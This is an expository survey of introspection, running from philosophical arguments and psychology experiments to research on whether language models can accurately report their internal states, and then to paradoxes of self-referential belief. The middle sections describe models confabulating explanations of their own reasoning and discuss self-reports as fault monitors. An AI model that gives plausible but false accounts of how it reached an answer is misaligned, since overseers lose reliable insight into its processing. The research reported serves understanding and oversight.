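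### Williamson's argument

Timothy Williamson argued in 2000 that, trivial cases aside, there is no mental state that people can always know they are in. He imagines someone who feels very cold at dawn, warms up extremely slowly, and feels hot by noon. This person thinks about how cold they feel throughout the morning. Divide the morning into milliseconds, and suppose for the sake of argument that:

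1. Whenever the person feels cold, they know that they feel cold.
2. If they know at one moment that they feel cold, they still feel cold a millisecond later.

The second claim rests on how little changes in a millisecond. The person can't tell the two moments apart and is almost equally confident at both that they feel cold. If they no longer felt cold at the later moment, their confidence then would be misplaced. Williamson concludes that their confidence a millisecond earlier would have been too unreliable to count as knowledge.

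The two claims together lead to a contradiction. The person feels cold at dawn, so by the first claim they know it, and by the second they still feel cold a millisecond later. Repeating these steps implies that they feel cold at noon, when they actually feel hot. Williamson rejects the first claim. He thinks the same argument works for any state that a person can gradually enter or leave, including believing or knowing something. If so, positive introspection fails for knowledge, because a person can know φ without being able to know that they know it.

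Some critics suspect that the argument works only because "cold" is vague, like the argument that removing single grains never turns a heap of sand into something else. Williamson replied that stipulating a precise boundary for feeling cold would not undermine the argument, since the person still couldn't detect exactly when they crossed it. Selim Berker objected in 2008 that the second claim assumes the feeling and the person's belief about it can differ near the boundary, which someone with a view like Shoemaker's would deny. A defender of self-knowledge could also make the weaker claim that people who feel cold always have good reason to believe it, even if they don't always know it.

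Williamson's second claim seems false for a robot that looks up explicit beliefs. A sentence is either in its belief store or not, and an accurate search can detect its removal immediately. The robot can know that the sentence was there at one moment even if it is gone a millisecond later.

The argument is more relevant to a system whose confidence changes gradually. Suppose such a system counts as believing φ when its confidence is at least 0.50, and its monitor reads that confidence with an error of up to 0.01 either way. A reading of 0.51 or more guarantees that the system believes φ. But if its true confidence is 0.505, the reading may be 0.50, which would also fit a true confidence of 0.495. The system then believes φ but can't tell from its monitor that it does. A more accurate monitor would narrow the range of doubtful cases, but only a perfectly accurate one would eliminate them.

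### Knowing what one believes and knowing why

Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by noticing what they do and say. Nichols and Stich consider a strict version of this idea, in which a person relies only on observed behaviour and background knowledge. They retell a joke in which one behaviourist greets another with "You're fine. How am I?", and they find the strict version absurd.

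They also cite experiments in which people reported their thoughts accurately while showing little outward behaviour. In one, people decided whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order, then described how they did it. They reported recalling strings of letters from the alphabet, and their response times correlated with the number of letters they recalled. Ryle could reply that he also counted silent speech among the things people notice about themselves. This reply makes his view more plausible, but it means that people have evidence about themselves that others don't have.

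Inference matters more when people explain *why* they think or act as they do. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in 1977. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and almost all of them denied that position had mattered when the experimenters asked.

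Nichols and Stich describe another experiment, in which people received electric shocks after taking a placebo. The experimenters told some of them that the pill would cause palpitations, irregular breathing and butterflies in the stomach. These people tolerated stronger shocks, presumably because they blamed the pill for symptoms of fear, but most denied that being told about the pill had affected them.

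Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using general theories about the causes of behaviour. Nichols and Stich accept this, but point out that it is largely compatible with their proposed monitoring mechanism, which detects a person's own mental states. The shoppers could have correctly reported that they preferred the stockings on the right but been wrong about why. Nichols and Stich therefore distinguish *detecting* a mental state, which they attribute to the monitoring mechanism, from *reasoning* about its causes and effects, for which people use the same theory of mind they apply to others.

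Small children can also misreport where their beliefs came from. In studies by the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues, three-year-olds learned what was in a drawer by seeing it, being told, or working it out from a clue. They knew what was there but often said they had seen it when somebody had told them.

A machine that stores its conclusions but not how it reached them can be wrong about why it believes them. If a user asks why it believes φ, it can look for premises that would support φ and present them as its reason, even if it never used them. Programs that keep a trace of their reasoning, such as Meta-AQUA and Doyle's SEAN, can report the steps they took. But even a trace may omit the real cause. Suppose a robot has to choose one of four identical blocks, and its vision program always lists the block on the right first. The planner takes the first block on the list and records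 that it was "a suitable block". The record is true, but it doesn't explain why the robot chose that block over the others.

The robot could find the cause by rearranging the blocks several times and noticing that it always picked the one on the right. It would then be learning about itself from its behaviour, as Ryle described, and an engineer watching it could learn the same thing.

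## How well do language models know their own internal states?

A language model can learn about itself from its behaviour, as the blocks robot did, by reading what it has written. Testing whether it can report what happens inside it is harder. Researchers have to compare its reports with activations, the numbers the network computes for each token at each layer, rather than with a list of stored sentences. Training also teaches a model to imitate human descriptions of thinking, so it can describe its thoughts convincingly even if nothing inside it matches the description.

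A model's self-report should meet three conditions to count as introspection. It has to be accurate. The state it describes has to cause it, so that the report would change if the state did. It also has to be better than what an outsider could infer from the same behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model. This is accurate, but the model may be repeating what it learned in training without examining anything.

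### Does introspection require privileged access?

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own states that other people lack. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition of introspection that doesn't require it. Under this definition, a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and is linked to that state by a causal process.

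Comșa and Shanahan tried this definition on Google's Gemini models. They asked a model to write a short poem about elephants and explain how it had done so. The model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done, and they conclude that it was imitating the way people describe writing. Their other case concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the system picks each token from the probabilities the model computes. When simply asked to estimate its temperature, the model usually denied having one, but it could sometimes infer the temperature from the style of its own text. They count this inference as introspection because the temperature affected the text and the text affected the answer.

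Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a patient who reads a thermometer and reports a fever isn't introspecting. For a model to count as introspecting, they require its process for learning about its internal state to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their first experiment, four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. In the second experiment, other models judged the same sentences. No model did better than chance, and the model that wrote a sentence was no more accurate than the others.

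Temperature is a poor test of privileged access in general, though. It acts on the probabilities after the network has computed them, so the network gets information about it only through the text. A model that fails to report its temperature might still be able to report states that the network computes.

This dispute is partly about what to call introspection. A model that notices its own writing has become erratic is useful whether or not anyone calls it introspective. But Song and colleagues' standard is better for developers, who gain little from asking a model about itself if another program could give the same answer by reading the same text.

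### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested privileged access by having models predict their own behaviour. For example, they asked a model to predict the second character of its completion of a given sentence, without writing the completion first. They also asked whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that brought more wealth.

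Before they were trained to predict their own behaviour, the models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of task that weren't in those examples. They also trained other models on the same examples to predict that model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. Similarly, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Training GPT-4o on more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, because its accuracy stopped improving at about 35%.

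The predictions also shifted when the model's behaviour changed. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how GPT-4o behaved on other prompts. On prompts where the old and new behaviour differed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The extra training did not include predicting the new behaviour.

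Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. To find the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally produce "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". As with Byrne's rule, the model doesn't need to look inward. Simulating itself gives it an advantage over outsiders, but Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that this doesn't show that the model represents anything about its own states. A model can compute what it would say without believing that it is in a certain state.

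Self-simulation would also explain why the models couldn't beat the simple baseline at predicting the main character of a story they would write or the sentiment of a review, since a long response is hard to simulate before writing any of it. It matters more in practice whether a model can predict if it will abandon its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" GPT-4o predicted this about Llama at least as well as Llama did, with 76.5% accuracy compared with 74.5%.

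A model could also predict itself better than another model does without introspecting, simply because the other model is less similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by comparing 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used to start training.

One study measured each model's preference between two similar sentences, only one of them grammatical, in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the probabilities the model assigned to the sentences. The other was the model's answer when asked which sentence was better English. If a model uses its own probabilities when it answers, its stated judgements should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model, but they did not. The models were mostly right about grammar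 by both measures, but the two measures agreed only weakly, with a score of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A similar test on predicting the next word gave the same result.

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out that this conclusion rests on null results, which a weak test can also produce. The models also had no training in self-prediction, whereas those in *Looking Inward* performed poorly until they had it. So the findings are compatible, since a model may not use its own probabilities when asked about grammar yet still be able to learn to predict its short answers. Researchers could find out how much of that learned advantage comes from resemblance by repeating the self-prediction experiment with near-twins as the outsiders.

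Models can also describe tendencies they acquired in training. Song, Mahowald and Hu cite work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure code and found that the models could then state that their code was insecure. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a choice. The models accurately reported these weights, which they could not have inferred from common sense. But the training may have stored a fact about the model along with the habit, in which case the model would be recalling that fact rather than observing its own decision.

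### Injecting a concept

Lindsey tested whether a model can observe a state as it occurs by creating the state himself. He recorded a model's activations when a prompt asked about a particular word, such as "bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference is a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents the concept. Adding this vector to the activations at one layer makes the model more likely to talk about bread. The input text stays the same, so someone who reads only the input has no evidence of the change.

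Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 that a researcher could inject thoughts into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The model succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey ran these experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the success rate may be out of date.

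The model's report of an injection must come before the injected concept appears in its output, because afterward the model could infer the injection by reading what it wrote. In one case, with an injection in a late layer, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence where it made no sense, and then changed its answer. Lindsey doesn't count this as introspection, because anyone reading the sentence could have made the same inference.

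Injection might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. In another version of the prompt, he invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials, so it wasn't claiming to detect a thought just so it could mention the word.

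The model did much worse when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment. He asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, and injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 responses suggested that the model had recognized the concept. A monitor that works only when someone has described the fault in advance would miss many of the faults a designer most needs to know about.

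Even a small rate of false alarms could make such a monitor useless. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Suppose a model has an internal fault in one conversation in 1,000, and it detects 20% of these faults but raises a false alarm in 3% of the other conversations. In 100,000 conversations, it would raise 20 correct alarms and about 3,000 false ones. A developer would need far more than 100 control trials before relying on the model's reports.

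In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to give "bread" as an answer where it made no sense. When he asked about the answer, the model said it was an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the answer, the model accepted the answer as intentional. It seems to have used its earlier activations to decide whether the word was its own. This is good evidence that the internal state affected the report. It also shows how the report can be wrong, since the model had not chosen the word in either case.

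### Detecting an injection without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Qwen3-235B detected an injection in up to 53.9% of its coherent responses, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, though there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

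The wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. About 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. A model may guess correctly only because the injection is still pushing it to say the word. Qwen named the injected concept far less often when the injection stopped before the answer began, which supports this explanation.

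They also found more evidence of a bias towards "yes" than Lindsey had. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. At a layer and strength where this didn't happen, Qwen still claimed in 29% of its coherent answers to feel as though it had hands. It detected injections more often than this at the same setting, so bias doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, but it could explain a good part of it.

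In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism inside a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. Some of its internal features, which they call gates, promote the answer "no" by default. An injected concept activates other features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates. The features that lead the model to name the concept are largely separate and lie in later layers. For some pairs of concepts that the model detected well, it also detected injections in two exactly opposite directions. A single direction that made the model say "yes" could not produce this result.

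Training has a large effect on whether a model reports an injection. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect one about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, training on example answers did not solve this problem. Training on pairs of answers, which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another, nearly eliminated the false alarms. Macar and colleagues also removed the part of Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests. Its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Gemma had apparently learned to deny having thoughts, so it failed to report many of the injections it could detect.

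A model's "no" is weak evidence that nothing inside it registered the injection. Lederman and Mahowald found that even when their models answered "no", the middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection, and later layers suppressed the signal. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also reports faint signs of detection in the probabilities of Qwen-32B's possible answers, even when the injection was confined to an earlier turn of the conversation.

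Singh and colleagues argue that even successful detection may have little to do with monitoring internal states. In the original experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials without an injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injected thought in these trials. Even when offered a third answer, that the text had manipulated the model, both models failed to distinguish these trials from those with an injection.

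This is a serious objection to the claim that the models recognize injections, but less so to the claim that they detect something unusual in their own processing, since an instruction to be obsessed with bread may well produce unusual activations. The models would then be right that something was odd but wrong about its source. Minsky's B-brain had a similar limitation, since it could detect repetition without understanding the subject. Such a monitor could still prompt a system to stop and check its work.

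Singh and colleagues require more than this, because a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number in the network exceeded a threshold, without representing anything about the network's thoughts. Lindsey also lists an internal representation of the state as a criterion, but says he has only indirect evidence for one. Accuracy rates alone are unlikely to show whether a model has such a representation, because the simple rule and a richer form of self-monitoring could give the same answers.

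### Locating a change

A bias towards answering "yes" can distort the results of yes-or-no questions. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, avoided this problem by altering the activations for one of nine numbered sentences and asking the model which one they had altered. At the best setting, OLMo 3 32B chose the right sentence 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. This model had not been trained as an assistant, so a model can report at least this fact about its activations without such training. But when the researchers altered a slightly later layer, accuracy fell to 37.7%.

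They also trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's activations just before it answered. The classifier was right 99.1% of the time. Early in the model's training, the classifier was already right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. Even on a network with random weights, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time.

Whether the model has privileged access here depends on what an outsider can see. An outsider who sees only the text has to guess, because the text is the same whichever sentence the researchers alter. But one who can read the activations and has a few hundred labelled examples can beat the model with a very simple program. Rubin and colleagues conclude that the alteration leaves an obvious trace, and that a model could report it without any general ability to inspect its own computation. Asking a model about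 itself would be most useful for states that leave no such trace.

### Monitoring competing beliefs

Injected concepts are artificial, so it would be useful to know whether models can report states that arise in ordinary use. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a prompt contradicts something a model knows. For instance, the prompt might include the claim that an encyclopedia gives New York as the capital of France, followed by a question about what the capital is. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues treat the internal representations of Paris and New York as competing beliefs. These representations can influence the answer in a similar way to explicit beliefs, though they are not stored sentences.

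To measure a belief's strength, they took the model's activations at many points in its reasoning and inserted each into a separate prompt that led the model to describe what it contained. If the description mentioned Paris, the belief in Paris counted as present at that point. Its dominance is

dominance of a belief = points where the belief is present / points examined

If researchers examine 200 points and find Paris at 90 of them and New York at 30, Paris has a dominance of 0.45 and New York 0.15, a difference of 0.30 in favour of Paris. In Gemma 3 27B, the typical difference in favour of the true answer was 0.45 when the prompt contained no false claim. It fell to −0.22 when the prompt attributed a false claim to an anonymous Reddit post, and to −0.40 when it attributed the claim to a reliable source. Strengthening the belief the model had not chosen usually shifted its final answer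 towards that belief, so the measure seems to reflect something that affects behaviour.

They then tested whether the models could report these strengths. A model saw 30 questions, each labeled 1, 2 or 3 for the strength of one of its beliefs, and had to predict the label for new questions without being told what the labels meant. On factual questions, the models were right between 42% and 54% of the time, where chance is 33%. On a harder task about what a pronoun refers to, Gemma reached 39% to 43%, and Llama 3 70B did barely better than chance.

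Singh and colleagues showed that simple classifiers could do just as well on the factual questions. They trained the classifiers on two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome", as represented at the network's input, before any layer had processed them. The classifiers received neither the rest of the prompt nor any sign that it contained a false claim.

| Model and belief | Model predicting its own state | Classifier given two names |
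|---|---|---|
| Llama, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma, true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, false answer | 42% | 50% |

The comparison isn't quite even, because the classifiers learned from more than the 30 examples the models were given. But it shows that the names alone contain enough information to predict the labels this well. Singh and colleagues suspect that the labels partly reflect how common the names are, since well-known facts are more stable in models.

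Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had anticipated the worry that the models were only using patterns in the text, so they injected a representation of the false answer while leaving the text unchanged. The share of factual questions on which Gemma rated its belief in that answer as strong rose from 17% to 47%. Singh and colleagues reply that if the model bases its prediction on the names, altering how it processes a name would also alter the prediction. The experiment therefore supports a causal link between state and report, but it does not show that the model has an advantage over outsiders.

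### Explaining an addition

People most often ask a model to explain how it reached an answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together, the two results gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described the method taught at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

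The model's explanation describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, but the network used a different method. Lindsey cites such failures as a reason not to assume self-reports are accurate. The model learned to add by getting better at predicting answers, and it learned to explain addition from people's written explanations. Nothing in this training required the explanation to match the calculation. Similarly, the shoppers who praised the quality of identical stockings gave a plausible general reason for a choice that had another cause.

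If the model had written out the carrying before it answered, those steps could have helped produce the answer. Even then, they might not be a complete account of what determined it. Li notes in *Introspective Interpretability* that many studies have found no guarantee that a model's written reasoning reflects how it decided.

### Which self-reports have support

These experiments support some kinds of self-report much better than others.

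| What the model reports | Is it accurate? | Does the state cause the report? | Does it beat an outsider who sees the same text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short answer it would give | About half the time, after training | Probably | Yes, against the models tested |
| That something unusual is happening inside it | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, for injected concepts |
| Which concept a researcher injected | Seldom | Yes, but perhaps only by pushing it to say the word | Yes, when it is right |
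| Which sentence a researcher altered | Usually, at the best setting | Yes | Yes |
| How strong its competing beliefs are | Somewhat better than chance | Probably | No |
| Its sampling temperature | No better than chance | Only through its text | No |
| How it did a calculation in its head | Not in the addition example | No evidence that it does | No evidence that it does |

A developer could reasonably treat a model's report that something seems wrong as a reason to investigate, if tests have shown that false alarms are rare. The model's explanation of what went wrong deserves much less trust.

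Training may improve models' explanations of themselves. Li proposes training models to describe their own computations, using the results of experiments on their internals as the correct answers. She reports early evidence that a model learns to explain itself better than another model learns to explain it, especially when there are few training examples. But training a model to describe itself also changes it, so descriptions that were correct at the start may become false, and researchers may have to keep repeating the experiments that produced them. A model may also learn to rely on something that tends to accompany the state it should report, rather than on the state itself. Rubin and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues, who found this problem in accurate self-reports and reduced it by altering the internal state during training, so that a report was correct only if it followed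 the state.

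## Why can beliefs about one's own beliefs lead to contradiction?

Beliefs about one's own beliefs can lead to contradiction because adding such a belief changes the beliefs it describes. This can happen even to a robot that stores its beliefs as sentences and can search the store to find exactly what is there. Such a robot has better access to itself than a language model, which may be wrong about itself because its reports depend only loosely on what happens inside it.

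### The trap in the striped-block example

When the striped block appears, the blocks robot searches its store and finds nothing about the block. Suppose the robot records this as "I know nothing about the striped block." That sentence is about the striped block, so if the robot knows it, the robot knows something about the block and the sentence is false.

Bolander turns this into a formal derivation. He counts a sentence as being about the striped block if it contains the block's name. Let φ be the sentence "For every sentence x, if x is about the striped block, I do not know x", or in symbols:

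∀x (About(x, striped) → ¬Kx)

Here ∀x means "for every x" and K means "I know". The robot also assumes that whatever it knows is true. It can then reason as follows:

1. I know φ.
2. Whatever I know is true, so φ is true.
3. φ contains the name of the striped block, so φ is about the striped block.
4. By φ, I know no sentence about the striped block, so I do not know φ.

Steps 1 and 4 contradict each other. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the robot could prove both that the striped block is on the floor and that it isn't. The designer only wanted to record ignorance without listing every possible position, but the words "every sentence" introduced self-reference.

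*Languages with Self-Reference II* (Perlis, 1988) gives a similar example. An agent has exactly two beliefs and then comes to believe that it has exactly two. It now has three, so the new belief is false. If the new belief had been that it had *at least* two, it would have stayed true. Perlis takes this to show that beliefs about one's beliefs need some notion of time. The robot could therefore record "Until now, I knew nothing about the striped block", which stays true once stored.

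Bolander repairs this by narrowing the claim. He first limits it to sentences that don't mention knowledge, which excludes φ itself. This isn't enough, because the robot knows by logic alone that "The striped block is on the floor or it is not on the floor" is true, and that sentence is about the block and doesn't mention knowledge. He then limits the claim to simple sentences such as "The striped block is on the floor" and their negations. This version still has a counterexample, since "The striped block is the striped block" is a simple sentence that the robot knows by logic. The robot could avoid the problem by claiming only that it doesn't know the block's position, which is all it needs to claim in order to ask its question.

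### The knower paradox

The robot could also escape by deleting φ, since it had no proof of φ to begin with. In 1960, David Kaplan and Richard Montague described a paradox that is harder to escape, because it comes with a proof. It concerns this sentence about someone called X:

S: X does not know sentence S.

Let S be the sentence "X does not know S", where X is a reasoner. Suppose that X knows S. Nobody can know something false, so S is true, which means that X does not know S. This contradicts the supposition, so X does not know S. That conclusion is S itself, so we have proved S. If X can follow this proof, X knows S too. X therefore both knows S and does not know it.

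The difficulty arises when X reasons about itself. Someone else, Y, can follow the proof and know S without difficulty, because S is only about what X knows.

Leaving phrases such as "this sentence" out of the robot's language doesn't prevent the paradox if the robot can do arithmetic and make general statements about what it knows.

### How arithmetic produces self-reference

The reason is a result called the diagonal lemma, which uses a method that Kurt Gödel introduced in 1931. He gave every sentence a code number, so that statements about sentences could become statements about numbers. Suppose the codes for A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3. The string CAB then gets the number

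2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600

The bases are the prime numbers and the exponents are the codes of the letters, both in order. Since 600 has only one factorization into primes, anyone can recover the string CAB from it. The same method works for sentences of logic, although their numbers are enormous.

The next step uses templates, which are sentences with a gap for a number, such as "___ is even". A template has a code number too, and one can put that number in the template's own gap. Working out the code number of the resulting sentence is a mechanical calculation, so a language with enough arithmetic can describe it. Now consider this template, α:

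α: I do not know the sentence that results from putting template ___'s number in its own gap.

Let the code number of α be *a*, and put *a* in the gap:

β: I do not know the sentence that results from putting template *a*'s number in its own gap.

Template *a* is α, and putting its number in its own gap results in β. So β is true exactly when the robot does not know β:

β ↔ ¬Kβ

The arrow ↔ means "exactly when". The robot can prove this equivalence from a small set of axioms for addition and multiplication. β contains no word like "this", and the robot's designer can't remove β by banning any single suspicious word.

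The same construction works for any property of sentences that the language can express. For instance, replacing "I do not know" with "I do not believe" gives a sentence that is true exactly when the robot does not believe it.

### Principles that cannot all hold

The simplest consequence is a version of a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. Suppose a reasoner knows every true sentence in its language and no false one, so that Kβ ↔ β. Together with β ↔ ¬Kβ, this implies Kβ ↔ ¬Kβ, a contradiction. Bolander remarks that this result never worried AI researchers much, since nobody expected to build an agent that knew everything.

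Two other theorems, one by Montague and one by Richmond Thomason, caused more concern because their assumptions are weaker. Bolander added a third in his thesis. For each theorem, the principles marked in the table contradict one another if they apply to every sentence in a language that contains β. In Montague's theorem, B means "knows", and in the other two it means "believes".

| Principle | In symbols | In words | Montague | Thomason | Bolander |
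|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Bφ → φ | Whatever it believes is true | ✓ | | |
| Self-trust | B(Bφ → φ) | It believes that if it believes φ, φ is true | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Arithmetic | Bφ, if basic arithmetic proves φ | It believes basic arithmetic and logic | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Closure | B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | It believes what follows from its beliefs | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Consistency | ¬(Bφ ∧ B¬φ) | It never believes a sentence and its negation | | ✓ | ✓ |
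| Positive introspection | Bφ → BBφ | If it believes φ, it believes that it does | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Negative introspection | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | If it does not believe φ, it believes that it does not | | | ✓ |

Montague's theorem (1963) is a formal version of the knower paradox. It uses a sentence β that is true exactly when the reasoner does not know β. Whatever the reasoner knows is true, so if it knew β, β would be true and it would not know β. It therefore does not know β. But the reasoner can follow this argument, because it knows arithmetic and knows that whatever it knows is true. Since it also knows whatever follows from what it knows (closure), it knows that it does not know β. It also knows that β is true exactly when it does not know β, so it knows β after all.

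Thomason showed in 1980 that the problem also arises for belief, even though beliefs can be false. His theorem drops the truth principle but keeps self-trust, the assumption that the reasoner believes its beliefs are true. The reasoner can therefore repeat the second half of Montague's argument, and ends up believing both β and "I do not believe β". By positive introspection, it also believes "I believe β". It therefore believes a sentence and its negation, which violates consistency.

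Bolander's theorem also drops the assumption of self-trust. The reasoner need not be right about anything beyond arithmetic, or even believe that it is. It only has to be consistent, have full access to its beliefs and believe what follows from them. The proof uses the belief version of the sentence, β, which is true exactly when the reasoner does not believe it (β ↔ ¬Bβ).

1. Suppose the reasoner believes β. It believes, by arithmetic, that if β is true then it does not believe β. By closure, it believes that it does not believe β.
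2. By positive introspection, it also believes that it *does* believe β.
3. Consistency rules out believing both, so the supposition was wrong. The reasoner does not believe β.
4. By negative introspection, it believes that it does not believe β.
5. It believes, by arithmetic, that if it does not believe β then β is true. By closure, it believes β.

Step 5 contradicts step 3. The theorem is surprising because KD45, the standard logic of an ideal believer, combines closure, consistency and both introspection principles without contradiction. KD45 avoids the contradiction because its language cannot express β. A reasoner that can do arithmetic with the code numbers of its own sentences cannot be an ideal believer of this kind.

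Real reasoners don't satisfy closure, because they never derive every consequence of their beliefs. But a machine that uses these principles as rules of inference could still derive the contradiction, even with a modest time limit, because the derivation takes only a few steps.

### Belief as an operator and belief as a predicate

The usual way to avoid the contradiction is to make B an operator instead of a predicate. An operator attaches to a whole sentence, as "not" does. The theorems above concern predicates, which attach to a *name* of a sentence, such as its code number.

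The choice determines what a reasoner can say. Since a predicate attaches to names, a variable can take the place of the name, and the reasoner can make general statements about its beliefs. It can express "Some of my beliefs are false" as

∃x (Bx ∧ ¬True(x))

where ∃x means "there is an x". With an operator, Bx makes no more sense than "not Tuesday's number", because x stands for a thing and not for a sentence. The reasoner can still express "I do not believe that the striped block is on the floor", and can stack such statements as high as it likes, but it has to spell out each belief.

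In an example from Bolander, two software agents, Bill and Sue, search the internet for information about cool jazz on behalf of a third agent, Ole. Their reports show that Bill has visited every site Sue has. Ole should conclude that Bill knows everything about cool jazz that Sue knows. Ole can then question Bill alone and send Sue on another job. His conclusion covers all of Sue's knowledge of cool jazz, including facts Ole has never heard of, so he can't replace it with a list of individual facts.

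A designer could add a special operator for "knows at least as much as", but the agent would need a new symbol and new rules for each such notion, and the designer would have to foresee them all. With a predicate, the agent can define such notions itself.

Perlis argues that operators avoid contradiction only because the languages that use them can express so little. Suppose a program tells someone "Mr. Smith is here", and the person asks why it didn't say "John is here". To understand the question, the program has to consider what happens when one expression replaces another in a sentence. To follow a grammatical rule such as "if you make the subject plural, make the verb plural too", it needs variables that can stand for any expression. Perlis thinks any realistic language for everyday reasoning must support both.

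Constructing β used the same abilities, since it involved putting a number into the gap in a template. Perlis shows that the paradoxes return if a language with belief operators can also describe such substitutions and assert the results. Operators therefore prevent the paradoxes only if the designer also keeps the reasoner from talking freely about its own language. That restriction may be acceptable for a robot that stacks blocks, but less so for one that has to discuss what it said and how it could have said it better.

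### Keeping the principles away from dangerous sentences

Another approach keeps the predicate and the full language, but applies the principles to fewer sentences. The reasoner can still form β, but it can't use closure, introspection or the other principles to draw conclusions from it.

Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque took this approach in 1988, applying the principles only to what they called regular sentences. A sentence is regular if it doesn't mention knowledge, if it is built from regular sentences with "not", "and" or "every", or if it is the claim that someone knows a particular regular sentence. For example, "I know that I do not know that the striped block is on the white block" is regular. "Bill knows everything Sue knows" is not, because it applies "knows" to a variable.

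They proved that Montague's and Thomason's combinations of principles are each consistent if the principles apply only to regular sentences. Bolander objects that this gives up the advantage of using a predicate, since an operator can already express every regular sentence. An agent restricted in this way could form the sentence about Bill and Sue but couldn't reason about it.

### Self-reference as a cycle

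To find a larger set of safe sentences, Bolander draws a dependency graph. Each sentence is a point in the graph, and arrows lead from it to the sentences on which its truth depends. There are four kinds of arrow:

- from "not φ" to φ
- from "φ and ψ" to φ and to ψ
- from "every x is such that …" to each of its instances
- from Kφ to φ

Let p be "The black block is on the dotted block". The sentence "I know that I do not know p" has this path:

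K¬Kp → ¬Kp → Kp → p

One path ends at a plain fact about blocks, but the path from β never ends. β is a general statement about whichever sentence results from the substitution, and one of its instances is about β itself. Arrows lead from this instance to Kβ and then back to β. Bolander defines a self-referential sentence as one that lies on such a cycle.

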